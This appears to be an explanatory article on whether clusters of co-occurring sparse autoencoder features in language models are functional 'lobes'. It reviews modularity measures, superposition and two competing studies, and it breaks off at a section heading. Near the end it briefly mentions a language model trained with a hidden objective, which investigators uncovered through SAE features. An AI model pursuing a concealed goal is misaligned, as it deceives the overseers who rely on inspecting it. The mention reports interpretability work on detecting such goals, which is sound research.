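# Clusters of Co-occurring Sparse Autoencoder Features as Functional Lobes in Language Models

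## Modularity, polysemantic neurons and sparse autoencoders

At each layer, a language model turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, most of which have no obvious meaning on their own. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a smaller neural network that researchers train to rewrite this list as a sum of *features* from a dictionary of many thousands, with perhaps a few dozen active on a typical token. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a particular word, a grammatical construction or a subject.

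A dictionary of that size raises the question of how its features are related. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) grouped the features of one SAE by how often they fire in the same stretch of text. They likened the resulting groups, including one for mathematics and code, to the lobes of a brain. Researchers disagree about whether groups like these are working parts of the model or mostly reflect which subjects appear together in text. The disagreement depends on an older idea, modularity, and on why it proved hard to measure in neural networks.

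### What it means for a network to be modular

A trained network has *computational modularity* to the extent that we can divide it into parts that affect one another much less than they affect themselves. Similarly, a mechanic can understand or replace a car's radio while ignoring its brakes, because the two share little besides a battery. Modularity is relative to the chosen division, and a bad division makes any system look non-modular, so the usual practice is to search over many divisions and keep the one that scores best. The score must not reward putting the whole network into a single part, which trivially eliminates interaction between parts.

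Modularity interests researchers partly because they could study a modular network one piece at a time. Others approach it through *selection theorems*, results that would state which internal structures an optimisation process, such as evolution or gradient descent, tends to favour. *Selection Theorems* (CallumMcDougall, 2022) introduced a series of posts on modularity, several of them written with Lucius Bushnaq, from a project that began at the AI Safety Camp under John Wentworth's mentorship. Organisms are full of modules, and if training pushes networks the same way, a model's goals or its knowledge of the world might sit in separable parts of the network that people could inspect. Showing that training selects for modularity requires a way to measure it, and the available measures came from the general study of networks.

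### Measures that take neurons as the units

These measures first turn the neural network into a graph. Each neuron (a unit whose output is a single number) becomes a node, and the weight of an edge between two nodes represents how strongly the two neurons are related. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) uses the absolute value of the learned weight between neurons in adjacent layers, so building the graph requires only the trained weights and no data. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) uses both this graph and one whose edge weights are the squared rank correlation between two neurons' activations over a set of images. The correlation graph can link neurons that have no direct connection in the network.

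Both groups then used spectral clustering. This method computes the first few eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph, positions each neuron by its entries in those eigenvectors, and sorts the positions into a preset number of clusters (12 for Filan and colleagues). Neurons joined by heavy edges tend to be positioned close together.

The most popular score for the resulting groups is $Q$, which goes back to Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. Counting the edges inside groups is a poor test, because a large group will contain many edges by luck alone. So $Q$ subtracts the share that chance would put there, a rationale that *Modularity and community structure in networks* sets out. *Overlapping modularity at the critical point of k-clique percolation* (2013) gives the formula as a sum over groups:

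$$Q = \sum_{g=1}^{K}\left(\frac{l_g}{M} - \Big(\frac{d_g}{2M}\Big)^2\right)$$

For a weighted graph, $K$ is the number of groups, $M$ is the total edge weight, and $l_g$ is the weight of the edges inside group $g$. A node's weighted degree is the total weight of the edges that touch it, and $d_g$ is the sum of the weighted degrees of the nodes in group $g$. The first term is the share of edge weight that falls inside the group. The second is the share expected there if the graph were rewired at random while every node kept its weighted degree. The 2 appears because each edge touches two nodes.

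*Finding community structure in networks using the eigenvectors of matrices* points out that $Q$ is always 0 when every node is in one group, so putting all the nodes together cannot produce a high score. $Q$ can also be negative. If $K$ groups have equal weight and no edges run between them, $Q$ is $1 - 1/K$, so the maximum for two groups is 0.5.

Filan and colleagues preferred the normalised cut, a measure related to $Q$. It divides the weight of the edges leaving each group by the sum of its nodes' total edge weights, then adds up these fractions, so a lower value means better clustering. Because any unevenness in the weights will produce some clustering, they also compared each network with copies whose weights had been shuffled within each layer. Large image classifiers were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. In a smaller experiment to find out why, one network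 had to read two digits placed side by side and add them, a task that lends itself to two parallel streams of work. It beat its shuffled copies by more than a network whose two digits were always the same, but its raw normalised cut was no better.

A cluster found in a network's weights might still have no effect on what the network does. Hod and colleagues tested this by switching off each cluster and comparing the damage with that from switching off random sets of neurons of the same size in the same layer. The results were modest but hard to dismiss as noise. Clusters were disproportionately likely to matter more than the random sets, though they did not always matter more on average.

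The right measure for the edges is less settled. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, trained 270 small networks to read handwritten digits, dropped 21 that performed badly, and clustered the neurons of each layer by maximising $Q$ under eight definitions of similarity. Four are *upstream* definitions, which count two neurons as similar if they vary together across inputs or if the same changes to an input move them both. The other four are *downstream* definitions, which count two neurons as similar if changing them moves the outputs in similar ways or if the effect of one on the network's error depends on the other. Definitions of the same type mostly produced similar clusters, but there was little overlap between the upstream and downstream clusters.

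In the same experiments, Lange and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, raised $Q$ more than the other methods they tried. They traced the rise to neurons becoming near-copies of one another. A network can therefore have a high $Q$ because it is redundant, without having parts that do separate jobs.

### A rotation that hides two modules

All of this treats the neuron as the unit, and some recent work still does. In the simplest case, a module in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) is a contiguous block of neurons within a layer. The problem with using neurons as the unit is visible in a network small enough to work through by hand.

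Take two input neurons and two outputs, and suppose that two properties of the input matter, $a$ and $b$. Neuron 1 carries $a$ and neuron 2 carries $b$. Output $p$ copies $a$, and output $q$ copies $b$. The graph has two edges of weight 1, one from neuron 1 to $p$ and one from neuron 2 to $q$. Make each edge with its two ends a group. Then $M = 2$, each group has $l = 1$ and $d = 2$, and

$$Q = 2\left[\frac{1}{2} - \left(\frac{2}{4}\right)^2\right] = 0.5,$$

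which is the ceiling for two groups.

Now rotate the input axes by 45 degrees, so that the neurons carry mixtures:

$$n_1 = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad n_2 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

To produce the same outputs, the weights have to change to match:

$$p = \frac{n_1+n_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad q = \frac{n_2-n_1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Substituting shows that $p$ is still $a$ and $q$ is still $b$, for every possible input. The function is the same, and the computation still consists of two tracks that never meet. But every weight now has an absolute value of about 0.71, and the graph is four equal edges joining everything on one side to everything on the other. Group neuron 1 with $p$ and neuron 2 with $q$ as before. Each group now holds a quarter of the edge weight and half of the node totals, so

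$$Q = 2\left[\frac{1}{4} - \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^2\right] = 0.$$

Swapping the partners gives 0 again. Separating the inputs from the outputs gives −0.5, splitting off a single node gives −0.125, and every finer division is also negative. The highest possible score is therefore 0, the same as for the undivided network.

Changing the score does not help, because the best two-way normalised cut goes from 0 to 1. Using correlations does not help either. If $a$ and $b$ are independent and have equal variance, each rotated neuron has a squared correlation of one half with each output, so the four edges are again equal.

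Each neuron now responds to both properties. A *polysemantic neuron* responds to several unrelated things, and an edge from such a neuron combines their influences and so links otherwise unrelated modules. The problem extends beyond toy cases. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes most neurons in modern transformers (the type of network behind current language models) as polysemantic, though the same layer can also contain neurons with a single meaning.

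Lange and colleagues used this dependence on axes to predict that weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, would barely affect $Q$, because a rotation can change modularity a great deal without changing that sum. Weight decay instead raised $Q$. This result reflects how training behaves and does not contradict the arithmetic of the rotation.

Many layers in real networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating such a layer would change what it computes. This is much less of a constraint in the *residual stream*, the running total that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to, because the model applies no neuron-by-neuron nonlinearity there and little ties the features to the axes. Li and colleagues looked for lobes in the residual stream.

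### More features than dimensions

If rotation were the only problem, finding the right rotation and undoing it would solve it. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, argue that the neuron basis is the wrong one for interpretation and give two accounts of how features are represented. In the first, there are no more features than dimensions, but the feature directions are not aligned with the neurons, as in the example above. In the second, the model has more features than dimensions and stores them in *superposition*, using directions that are not at right angles. Mixtures of the two are possible. Bushnaq and colleagues tested the first account because it is simpler. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) also treats misalignment and superposition as separate causes of polysemantic neurons.

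A two-dimensional layer can hold three features in superposition, with directions 120 degrees apart, so that any two have a dot product of −0.5. When one feature fires alone at strength 1, a later layer measures 1 along that feature's direction and −0.5 along the other two, and ignoring negative values removes the error. When two features fire together at strength 1, each partly cancels the other, so the later layer measures 0.5 for each instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works well if the features rarely fire at the same time and badly if they often do. This fits the toy models that *Superposition as Lossy Compression* summarises, in which the sparsity of the features governs whether a neuron holds one feature or several.

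No rotation can undo this, because two axes cannot represent three features separately. Giving each feature its own entry requires more entries than the layer has dimensions. Researchers call the directions they use to describe a network's activity its *feature basis*, although a set with more directions than dimensions is not a basis in the strict mathematical sense.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds its features

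An SAE is trained to find such an enlarged set of directions from examples. Its input is a vector $x$ of $n$ numbers, the model's activity at one place in the network for one token. An *encoder* turns $x$ into a longer list $f$ of $m$ numbers, one for each SAE feature. $f_i$ is the *activation* of feature $i$ on that token, and it is zero for most features on most tokens. The number of features, $m$, is the *width* of the SAE.

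The *decoder* then tries to rebuild the input from the list:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\, d_i + b.$$

Here $b$ is a fixed offset and $d_i$, the *decoder direction* of feature $i$, is a vector in the same space as $x$. When the feature fires, it adds a multiple of $d_i$ to the reconstruction. Descriptions of a feature's position or geometry refer to this vector.

Both halves learn together, by gradient descent on a loss that Li and colleagues write as

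$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts how many features fired, and $\lambda$ sets how much extra error is acceptable in exchange for using one fewer feature. The count has no useful gradient for training, so a common substitute is the sum of the absolute activations, as in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025). Neither version directly rewards interpretable features, so any interpretability comes from training the SAE to describe each token with few features.

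An SAE's *L0* is the average number of features active per token. For the lobe study, Li and colleagues used an SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, a small open language model from Google. The SAE has about 16,000 features and an L0 of 41, so roughly one feature in 400 is active on a typical token.

The rotated network shows why we would expect SAEs to help with modularity. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are never negative and rarely present together. An input containing only $a$, at strength 1, sets both neurons to 0.71, so representing it takes two active neurons. A dictionary that contains the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ needs only one active feature. The same goes for $b$ and the direction $(-1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The penalty on active features therefore pushes the two decoder directions onto the diagonals, where each SAE feature represents one property. With these features as the input nodes, the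 graph has two separate edges and $Q$ returns to 0.5.

The hope is that a graph of SAE features would show modules that are not visible in a graph of neurons. Li and colleagues observe that SAE features tend to fire in more consistent contexts than neurons do, and take this as a sign that the features may be closer to the quantities the network computes with. But an *underlying feature*, a property that the network itself represents, need not match any SAE feature. The finding stated in the title of *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) is one reason for caution.

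### Spatial and computational modularity

Moving from neurons to SAE features introduces a second sense of "modular" that is easily confused with the first. Li and colleagues partition SAE features into *lobes* using only *co-occurrence*, meaning which features fire on the same stretch of text. Each feature also has a decoder direction, and *spatial modularity* is the tendency of features in the same lobe to point in similar directions. Li and colleagues left decoder directions out of the grouping so that they could test for spatial modularity afterwards.

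Comparing clusters of features to brain lobes makes them sound more like computational modules than they are. Nearby cells in a brain are more likely to be connected, so a map of where they are is a reasonable first guess at how they work. Closeness between directions in activation space doesn't imply any such connection.

Simple examples show that neither computational nor spatial modularity guarantees the other. If each module in the unrotated network had two features instead of one, with all four at right angles in a four-dimensional layer, the modules would still have no influence on each other. Computational modularity would be perfect, but features in the same module would be no closer together than features in different ones. A network could also have spatial modularity but very little computational modularity if a few dozen features shared a large common component, and so formed a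 tight clump, while later layers used each of them for a different purpose in combination with features from other clumps.

Co-occurrence is what Lange and colleagues call an upstream measure, because it depends on which inputs activate the features and doesn't test what the features do next. A French recipe will activate features for French and features for cooking together, whether or not either set affects the other. Lange and colleagues found that upstream and downstream measures grouped neurons differently in small digit classifiers. This doesn't establish that the same is true of SAE features in a language model, but it is enough reason not to assume that features that co-occur also work together.

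## The case for lobes: the study that found a mathematics and code cluster

Co-occurrence is weak evidence about how features work together, but researchers can measure it for every pair of features in a dictionary with one pass over a body of text. Li and colleagues did this in an October 2024 preprint and published a revised version in the journal *Entropy* in March 2025. Earlier researchers had noticed that related features sit near one another on two-dimensional maps of a dictionary, and Li and colleagues wanted to measure this pattern more precisely.

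They called this the "brain" scale. At the smaller "atom" scale, they looked for patterns such as the parallelogram formed by man, woman, king and queen. At the larger "galaxy" scale, they measured the overall shape of the cloud of decoder directions.

### Counting which features fire together

The SAE is for layer 12, near the middle of the network, and comes from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Li and colleagues ran their analysis on 50,000 documents from The Pile, a large public collection that includes web pages, books, computer code, scientific papers and chat logs. Each document is labeled with the subset it came from, and they later used these labels to find out what each lobe responds to.

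They took one stretch of at most 1,024 tokens from each document and cut it into blocks of 256 tokens, so each document supplied at most four blocks and the whole collection at most 200,000. A feature fires in a block if its activation goes above 1 on at least one token there. Two features co-occur if both fire in the same block.

Li and colleagues deliberately chose long blocks as a coarse "time resolution", to catch features that belong to the same document and not just to the same token. Two features can therefore co-occur without ever firing in the same sentence. With an average of 41 active features per token, a block holds about 10,500 non-zero activations, in a dictionary of about 16,000 features. If these activations were spread evenly and at random, each feature would appear in nearly half of all blocks. Real features fire far less evenly, and the threshold of 1 removes the weakest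 activations, but common features will still share many blocks with almost every other feature.

Li and colleagues record the counts in a table, which they call a histogram, with a row and a column for each feature. The entry $n_{ij}$ is the number of blocks in which features $i$ and $j$ both fired, and $n_i$ is the number in which feature $i$ fired. There are roughly 130 million pairs. Features that fire often share many blocks by chance, so the raw counts are a poor guide to which features belong together, and they are next converted into a score.

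### Five ways to score a pair

Li and colleagues tried five such scores, or *affinities*. For any pair of features $i$ and $j$, both fire in $m_{11}$ of the $N$ blocks, only $i$ fires in $m_{10}$, only $j$ fires in $m_{01}$, and neither fires in $m_{00}$.

The *simple matching coefficient* is the share of all blocks in which the two features agree, either because both fire or because neither does. *Jaccard similarity* ignores the blocks where neither fires, and is the share of the remaining blocks in which both do. The *Dice coefficient* divides the number of shared blocks by the average of the two features' totals. The *overlap coefficient* divides it by the smaller total, so it equals 1 whenever the rarer feature never fires without the commoner one. The *phi coefficient* is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

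$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{m_{11}m_{00} - m_{10}m_{01}}{\sqrt{n_i\,(N-n_i)\,n_j\,(N-n_j)}}$$

The numerator equals $N n_{ij} - n_i n_j$, which is zero when the two features fire together in exactly as many blocks as expected by chance. Phi is 1 if they always fire together, and −1 if each fires exactly when the other does not.

Suppose that two features each fire in 2,000 of the 200,000 blocks, and that they fire together in 200. Chance would put them together in only 20 blocks (2,000 × 2,000 ÷ 200,000), so they co-occur ten times as often as unrelated features of the same frequency. Each fires without the other in 1,800 blocks, and neither fires in 196,200. Then

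$$\phi = \frac{200 \times 196{,}200 - 1{,}800 \times 1{,}800}{2{,}000 \times 198{,}000} \approx 0.09.$$

Jaccard similarity is 200 ÷ 3,800, or about 0.05. Simple matching is 196,400 ÷ 200,000, or about 0.98. The table gives all five scores for this pair and two others. In one, two rare features never fire in the same block. In the other, a feature that fires in 90% of blocks fires together with a rarer one exactly as often as expected by chance.

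| Affinity | Formula | 2,000 blocks each, 200 shared | 100 blocks each, none shared | 2,000 and 180,000 blocks, 1,800 shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple matching | $(m_{11}+m_{00})/N$ | 0.98 | 0.999 | 0.11 |
| Jaccard | $n_{ij}/(n_i+n_j-n_{ij})$ | 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Dice | $2n_{ij}/(n_i+n_j)$ | 0.10 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Overlap | $n_{ij}/\min(n_i,n_j)$ | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Phi | as above | 0.09 | −0.0005 | 0 |

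Simple matching gives its highest score to the two rare features that never fire together, because almost all of the agreement it counts is joint absence. In the worked example, neither feature fired in 196,200 of the 196,400 matching blocks. For rare features, the score therefore mostly reflects how rare they are. Two features that each fire in 2,000 blocks would score 0.98 if they never fired together and 1 if they always did.

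The problem shrinks as features become more common. For two features that each fire in half of all blocks, simple matching equals $(1+\phi)/2$, so it carries the same information as phi.

The overlap coefficient has a different weakness, shown in the last column. A feature that fires nearly everywhere, such as one for commas, overlaps heavily with every rare feature without being related to any of them. Jaccard and Dice avoid both mistakes. They rank pairs in the same order, since Dice is $2J/(1+J)$ for a Jaccard similarity of $J$, but their scores are spaced differently, which can still affect the clusters.

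Only phi subtracts the co-occurrence expected by chance, but it can understate how closely two features are related when one is much more common than the other. For example, a feature for a particular Python library might fire in 2,000 blocks, all of them among the 20,000 where a general Python feature fires. The overlap coefficient is then 1, but phi is only about 0.30 because the general feature usually fires without the library feature.

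### Turning scores into lobes

The affinities form a weighted graph with features as nodes, which Li and colleagues divided by spectral clustering. The method gives each feature $i$ a number $y_i$, and tries to give similar numbers to features with a high affinity. If $A_{ij}$ is the affinity between two features, and $D_i$ is the sum of all of feature $i$'s affinities, the method looks for the numbers that minimise

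$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,(y_i-y_j)^2}{\sum_i D_i\,y_i^2}, \qquad \text{with } \sum_i D_i\,y_i = 0.$$

The numerator is large when features with a high affinity get very different numbers. The denominator and the side condition rule out the trivial answer of giving every feature the same number. If each $y_i$ were limited to two suitable values, one for each group, minimising the fraction would give the best two-way normalised cut, the measure that Filan and colleagues used on neurons. Finding that cut exactly is far too slow for thousands of features, but letting $y_i$ take any value turns the problem into a manageable eigenvector calculation. To make $k$ groups, the method uses several eigenvectors, as it did for graphs of neurons.

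Li and colleagues used the implementation in scikit-learn, a standard Python library, with its default settings, and varied the number of groups.

This procedure assumes that affinities are not negative, but phi often is. Features for code and features for dialogue, for example, presumably fire in the same blocks less often than chance, which would make their phi negative. A feature with enough negative affinities could have a $D_i$ of zero or less, and the calculation would break down. Li and colleagues published their code, but their paper does not explain how they handled negative values, which could affect the results.

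One option is to replace negative values with zero, which treats features that fire together less often than chance as unrelated. Another is to shift the whole scale, for instance to $(1+\phi)/2$. The pair in the worked example would then have an affinity of 0.545, barely above the 0.5 of an unrelated pair, and this faint signal would be mixed in with millions of meaningless edges. Anyone trying to reproduce the lobes would need to copy this step exactly and have a rule for any feature that never fires in the sample, because its phi is zero divided by zero.

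Spectral clustering also assigns every feature to a group and returns as many groups as the user requests. HDBSCAN, which *hdbscan is surprisingly effective at finding interpretable* applies to SAE features using the similarity of their directions, instead looks for dense clusters and can leave the points between them unassigned. Because spectral clustering would divide even noise into three lobes if set to produce three, a three-lobe partition is no evidence that the dictionary has three natural parts. The evidence has to come from what the lobes contain and whether they correspond to something that wasn't used to make them.

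### What the lobes respond to

When Li and colleagues used phi to group the features into two lobes, the lobes were roughly equal in size. One was active on code and mathematics, the other on English documents. When they used three lobes, the code and mathematics lobe stayed largely the same, and the English lobe split into one more active on short messages and dialogue, such as chat logs and parliamentary proceedings, and one more active on long scientific papers.

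The normalised cut penalises very small groups, so the method tends to produce balanced ones. The even split therefore does not show that half of the model's features are for code and mathematics.

To name the lobes, Li and colleagues separately ran 10,000 documents from The Pile through the model and again cut them into blocks of 256 tokens. They calculated the proportion of each lobe's features that fired in each block, then assigned the block to the lobe with the highest proportion. Using proportions prevents a large lobe from being chosen just because it has more features. They then counted the blocks assigned to each lobe within each of The Pile's subsets. The code and mathematics lobe received a disproportionate share of the blocks from code and mathematics subsets, and the other two lobes divided most of the rest in the way just described.

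The count measures how often a lobe wins, not by how much. If a block of code activates 30% of the features in one lobe, 28% in another and 27% in the third, the first lobe wins the block. A lobe could win nearly every block of code by such small margins, and the chart would look the same as if the other lobes had been inactive. The labels also describe documents, not individual features. A feature for the English comments in code could easily be assigned to the code and mathematics lobe, because it fires in the same blocks as the features for code.

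Even so, the labels are informative. The clustering had no access to the names of the subsets, yet its groups followed recognisable kinds of document, when they could have followed some other property, such as how often features fire. Li and colleagues also report that all five affinities produce a code and mathematics lobe, so the main result does not depend on which of the five is used. It is a little surprising that simple matching agrees with the others, given how it treats rare features. The agreement may be due to the common features, for which simple matching behaves much more like phi.

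### Testing whether lobes share directions

To compare the lobes with the decoder directions, Li and colleagues mapped the directions in two dimensions and coloured each feature by its lobe. They used t-SNE, a technique designed to keep near neighbours together when it reduces high-dimensional data to fewer dimensions. Features of the same colour formed visible regions on the map. Such maps can exaggerate or invent gaps between groups, so the researchers also ran two numerical tests, each aiming to reject the hypothesis that features that often fire together are scattered uniformly through activation space.

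One test compares two ways of clustering the same features. Li and colleagues ran spectral clustering again, this time using the cosine similarity of decoder directions as the affinity, and measured how well the result agreed with the lobes. Their measure was *adjusted mutual information* (AMI). The mutual information $I$ between two partitions is the amount by which knowing a feature's group in one of them reduces our uncertainty about its group in the other. Some of this will be accidental, especially with many small groups, so AMI subtracts the amount expected by chance, $E[I]$, and rescales:

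$$\text{AMI} = \frac{I - E[I]}{\tfrac{1}{2}(H_1 + H_2) - E[I]}$$

Here $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the entropies of the two partitions, which measure how uncertain a feature's group is before we know anything about the feature. The AMI is 1 for identical partitions and averages 0 for unrelated ones.

For comparison, Li and colleagues shuffled the labels of the direction-based clusters many times and recalculated the AMI. The real value was 954 standard deviations above the shuffled ones.

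The other test measured how well a simple model could predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction. Li and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 80% of the features and tested it on the remaining 20%. This model looks for the weighted sum of a direction's entries that best separates the lobes. They scored it by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the success rates for each lobe, so that always guessing the largest lobe would score no better than random guessing. The real directions scored 74 standard deviations higher than random directions of the same length put through the same test.

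These figures leave almost no doubt that the lobes and the directions are related, but they do not measure how closely. Li and colleagues do not state the size of either effect in their text. The plots in the October 2024 version show an AMI of about 0.06 in the shuffling test and a balanced accuracy of about 0.8. The caption does not give the number of lobes, but it was probably two, because the accuracy scale begins at 0.5, the accuracy expected from guessing between two lobes.

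The 954 standard deviations are consistent with the AMI estimate. Under standard statistical theory, the AMI of shuffled labels has a standard deviation of about 0.00006 for about 16,000 features in two equal groups. Multiplying that by 954 gives 0.06, which matches the plot.

An AMI of 0.06 is low. Two partitions that each split the features evenly in half would get this score if they agreed on about 64% of features, compared with 50% by chance. The result is so many standard deviations from chance because the dictionary is large. With a tenth as many features, the same level of agreement would be only about 95 standard deviations from chance. The match seems to be better for some larger numbers of clusters, since the scale on their plot goes up to about 0.2, but that is still far below 1.

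The logistic regression suggests a stronger link between a feature's direction and its lobe. A balanced accuracy of 0.8 means that direction alone identifies the lobe four times out of five. If a partition into two equal groups agreed with the lobes that often, its AMI would be about 0.28.

The two results are compatible because the regression is fitted to separate code features from English ones, so it can use whichever direction in the model's 2,304 dimensions does that best. The direction-based clustering has no such target and finds the most prominent division in the geometry, which evidently isn't the one between the lobes. The directions therefore contain a good deal of information about the lobes, but dividing the directions alone into two groups would not have produced the same lobes.

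Phi matched the geometry best of the five affinities on both tests, and Li and colleagues calculated the 954 and 74 standard deviations for phi. They also used agreement with the geometry to pick phi as the best affinity, so the lobes are not entirely independent of the geometry. Choosing among only five options could not produce results anywhere near this far from chance, but the effect sizes are the most favourable of the five.

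In an appendix, Li and colleagues also report a check that uses no clustering, and so avoids the questions about negative affinities and the number of groups. For each feature, they calculated phi with the feature most similar in direction, with others further down the similarity ranking, and with randomly chosen features. Features with more similar directions had higher phi coefficients. The pattern was clear at layer 12 and weaker at layer 0, the start of the network. I think this is some of the more persuasive evidence in the study because it does not depend on a particular partition, although it concerns neighbouring features and not lobes that contain thousands of them.

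### What Li and colleagues conclude

Li and colleagues conclude from the two tests that the lobes are "real and not a statistical fluke". They limit the claim about geometry to groups at a "coarse enough scale". They call the lobes *functional*, meaning that the features in a lobe tend to fire together.

The best reason to take the result seriously is that the SAE was not trained to produce it. The loss contains no term for which features fired 200 tokens earlier, and none that pulls the directions of related features together. Early work on superposition gave some reason to expect the opposite, since a network could reduce interference by spreading its features as far apart as possible. Yet one can usually predict from a feature's direction which kind of document it belongs to. Li and colleagues say they have not explained why this structure forms. Even with chance ruled out, it is also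 unclear whether the structure originates in the network or in the text.

The comparison with brains rests on location. In animal brains, neurons with similar functions usually sit close together. Li and colleagues give the examples of Broca's area, which is involved in producing speech, the auditory cortex, which processes sound, and the amygdala, which they associate mainly with emotion. If features that fire together also have similar directions, then a dictionary of features resembles a brain in this respect. In the journal version, but not the 2024 preprint, Li and colleagues say that their analogies are "playful" and "not meant to be precise". This caution is fair, because brain regions were identified partly by what people lose when those regions are damaged, and Li and colleagues did not switch off a lobe to see what the model could no longer do.

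The journal version also contains a more general suggestion that does not require the analogy to be exact. Neuroscientists can study single neurons, groups of neurons, or groups of groups, and they cannot know in advance which scale will be most fruitful. Li and colleagues think the same may be true of SAEs. Groups of features that fire together and have similar directions can be interpretable, so people could study them in their own right.

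They support this with *feature splitting*, an effect earlier researchers had observed in which a feature in a small SAE often corresponds to several narrower features in a larger one. For example, a single feature for Python code might become separate features for loops, imports and error messages. If the width of the SAE determines how narrow its features are, there is no special reason to treat individual features as the right unit, and a group of them may be just as good.

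That argument is reasonable, but it supports groups in general more than lobes. With about 16,000 features divided among three lobes, the average lobe has more than 5,000. Knowing that a lobe is active therefore reveals little beyond the type of document, which anyone could see by reading it. Groups of a few dozen features might be much more useful. Li and colleagues also made partitions with many more clusters and measured how well they matched the geometry, but they report labels only for the three-lobe version. The practical success they cite also came from individual features. Researchers had trained a language model to have a hidden objective, and one team of investigators quickly identified it by looking at SAE features that were active when the model behaved in potentially concerning ways.

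### Evidence from other models

The lobes come from one SAE on one layer of one small model, with text from one collection. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an attempt to repeat the analysis on another model, layer or SAE, although a little-known one may exist. The nearest thing to a test on a second layer is the comparison of neighbouring features at layers 0 and 12. The relationship was weaker at layer 0, so lobes may not look the same throughout the network.

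The closest related result comes from *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026), which uses a different method on GPT-2 Small, an older and smaller language model. It groups 2,048 features from a layer 6 SAE with a technique in the style of the Weisfeiler-Lehman algorithm, which compares graphs by repeatedly relabelling each node according to its neighbours. Python keywords, operators and brackets make up 33.1% of the tokens in one of the resulting clusters and 32.5% in another. Code-related features can therefore form groups in another model too, but this only loosely supports the case for lobes, because code has such distinctive tokens that many methods would probably pick it out.

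A further check in the same study used 600 Python snippets generated from templates. About 96% of the SAE's features (23,591 of 24,576) were active somewhere in those snippets. If Gemma's features behave similarly, the features outside a code and mathematics lobe also fire on code, and those inside it fire on code relatively more often. The size of the winning margins, which Li and colleagues do not report, would then be important for judging how specialised their lobes are.

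When the researchers recalculated the GPT-2 clusters from the Python snippets alone, they got almost the same clusters as with mixed text. The adjusted Rand index, another measure of agreement, was 0.944, where 1 means identical partitions and 0 means chance. Li and colleagues do not report rebuilding the lobes from a different collection of text and comparing them with the originals.

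## The view that most features are independent and co-occurring groups are small

Spectral clustering puts every feature in a lobe, so it can't show whether a typical feature regularly fires with any others. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom addressed that question in *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, posted in December 2024, two months after the lobe preprint. They asked whether researchers can safely interpret SAE features (which they call latents) one at a time. They concluded that most features are independent, and that a small fraction form groups whose members fire together more often than chance would predict. The groups they describe are small, several with only five to eight members, and concern narrow subjects, such as the days of the week or the senses of a single word.

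### Counting on single tokens

Clarke and colleagues used seven SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with widths doubling from 768 to 49,152 features, so they could see the effect of width. For Gemma-2-2b, they used Gemma Scope SAEs at four layers, including layer 12, where Li and colleagues found the lobes.

In this study, two features co-occur if both are active on the same token. For GPT-2 Small, a feature counted as active only if its activation exceeded 1.5, which removed some noise. For Gemma, the researchers ignored special tokens, such as the start-of-text marker, because so many features fired together on that marker that it dominated the results.

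They then compared these counts with the counts expected if features fired independently. The observed counts were more spread out, with many pairs firing together much less often than expected and some more often. As the SAEs got wider, the average pair co-occurred less, and pairs that co-occurred more than expected became less common.

The average co-occurrence count per pair is almost guaranteed to fall as the SAEs get wider. The number of active features in the GPT-2 SAEs levels off at about 30 per token, so each token has about 435 pairs of active features (30 × 29 ÷ 2), while the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the width. Quadrupling the width therefore cuts the average count by a factor of about 16, however the features are related. The decline in pairs that co-occur more than expected is more informative, because the expected counts fall too.

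Low co-occurrence counts are hard to interpret in the wide SAEs. With 30 of 49,152 features active per token, an average pair of independent features would fire together 0.8 times in two million tokens, roughly the size of one of the samples. A count of zero in such a sample is therefore almost no evidence about whether two features co-occur less often than chance.

Clarke and colleagues in effect mean that most features have no partner that they strongly tend to fire with. "Independent" is also a loose word for this result, because features that fire together less often than chance would predict are not independent. Some pairs surely do this, since a feature for "Monday" and one for "Friday" should never both correctly fire on the same token.

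### From a dense graph to isolated features

To find the groups, Clarke and colleagues built a graph in which each edge is weighted by the Jaccard similarity of the two features it connects. They chose this measure because a few features are active on very many tokens and would dominate raw co-occurrence counts. The resulting graph still had a huge number of weak edges connecting almost all the features.

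They therefore deleted every edge below a cutoff, which they chose by binary search so that no connected group had more than 200 features. Two features belong to the same group if a chain of remaining edges links them, even if the two never fire together. A feature with no remaining edges is *isolated*. Clarke and colleagues plot the share of features that belong to groups, but they give no percentage in the text and write only that "most" features are independent.

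The cutoff comes from the cap of 200 features per group, without testing whether an edge is stronger than chance. The cap alone would isolate many features. If we add edges at random to a large graph, one giant connected group forms once the average node has about one edge, when about 37% of nodes still have none. To keep every group under 200 in a graph of 16,000 features, we would have to stop even earlier. Co-occurrence graphs are clumpier than random ones, so the surviving edges connect fewer features, which should leave even more of them isolated.

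Isolated features can also be closely related to others. In layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, Clarke and colleagues found a group for the months of the year that lacks May. The SAE has a feature for May, but it is isolated. In layer 0 of Gemma-2-2b, a group for number words covers "two" to "ten" and omits "one". They checked whether the clustering had missed the feature for "one" and found that the feature does seldom fire with the others, even though its decoder direction is similar to a direction that picks out number words in general.

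### What happens as the SAE gets wider

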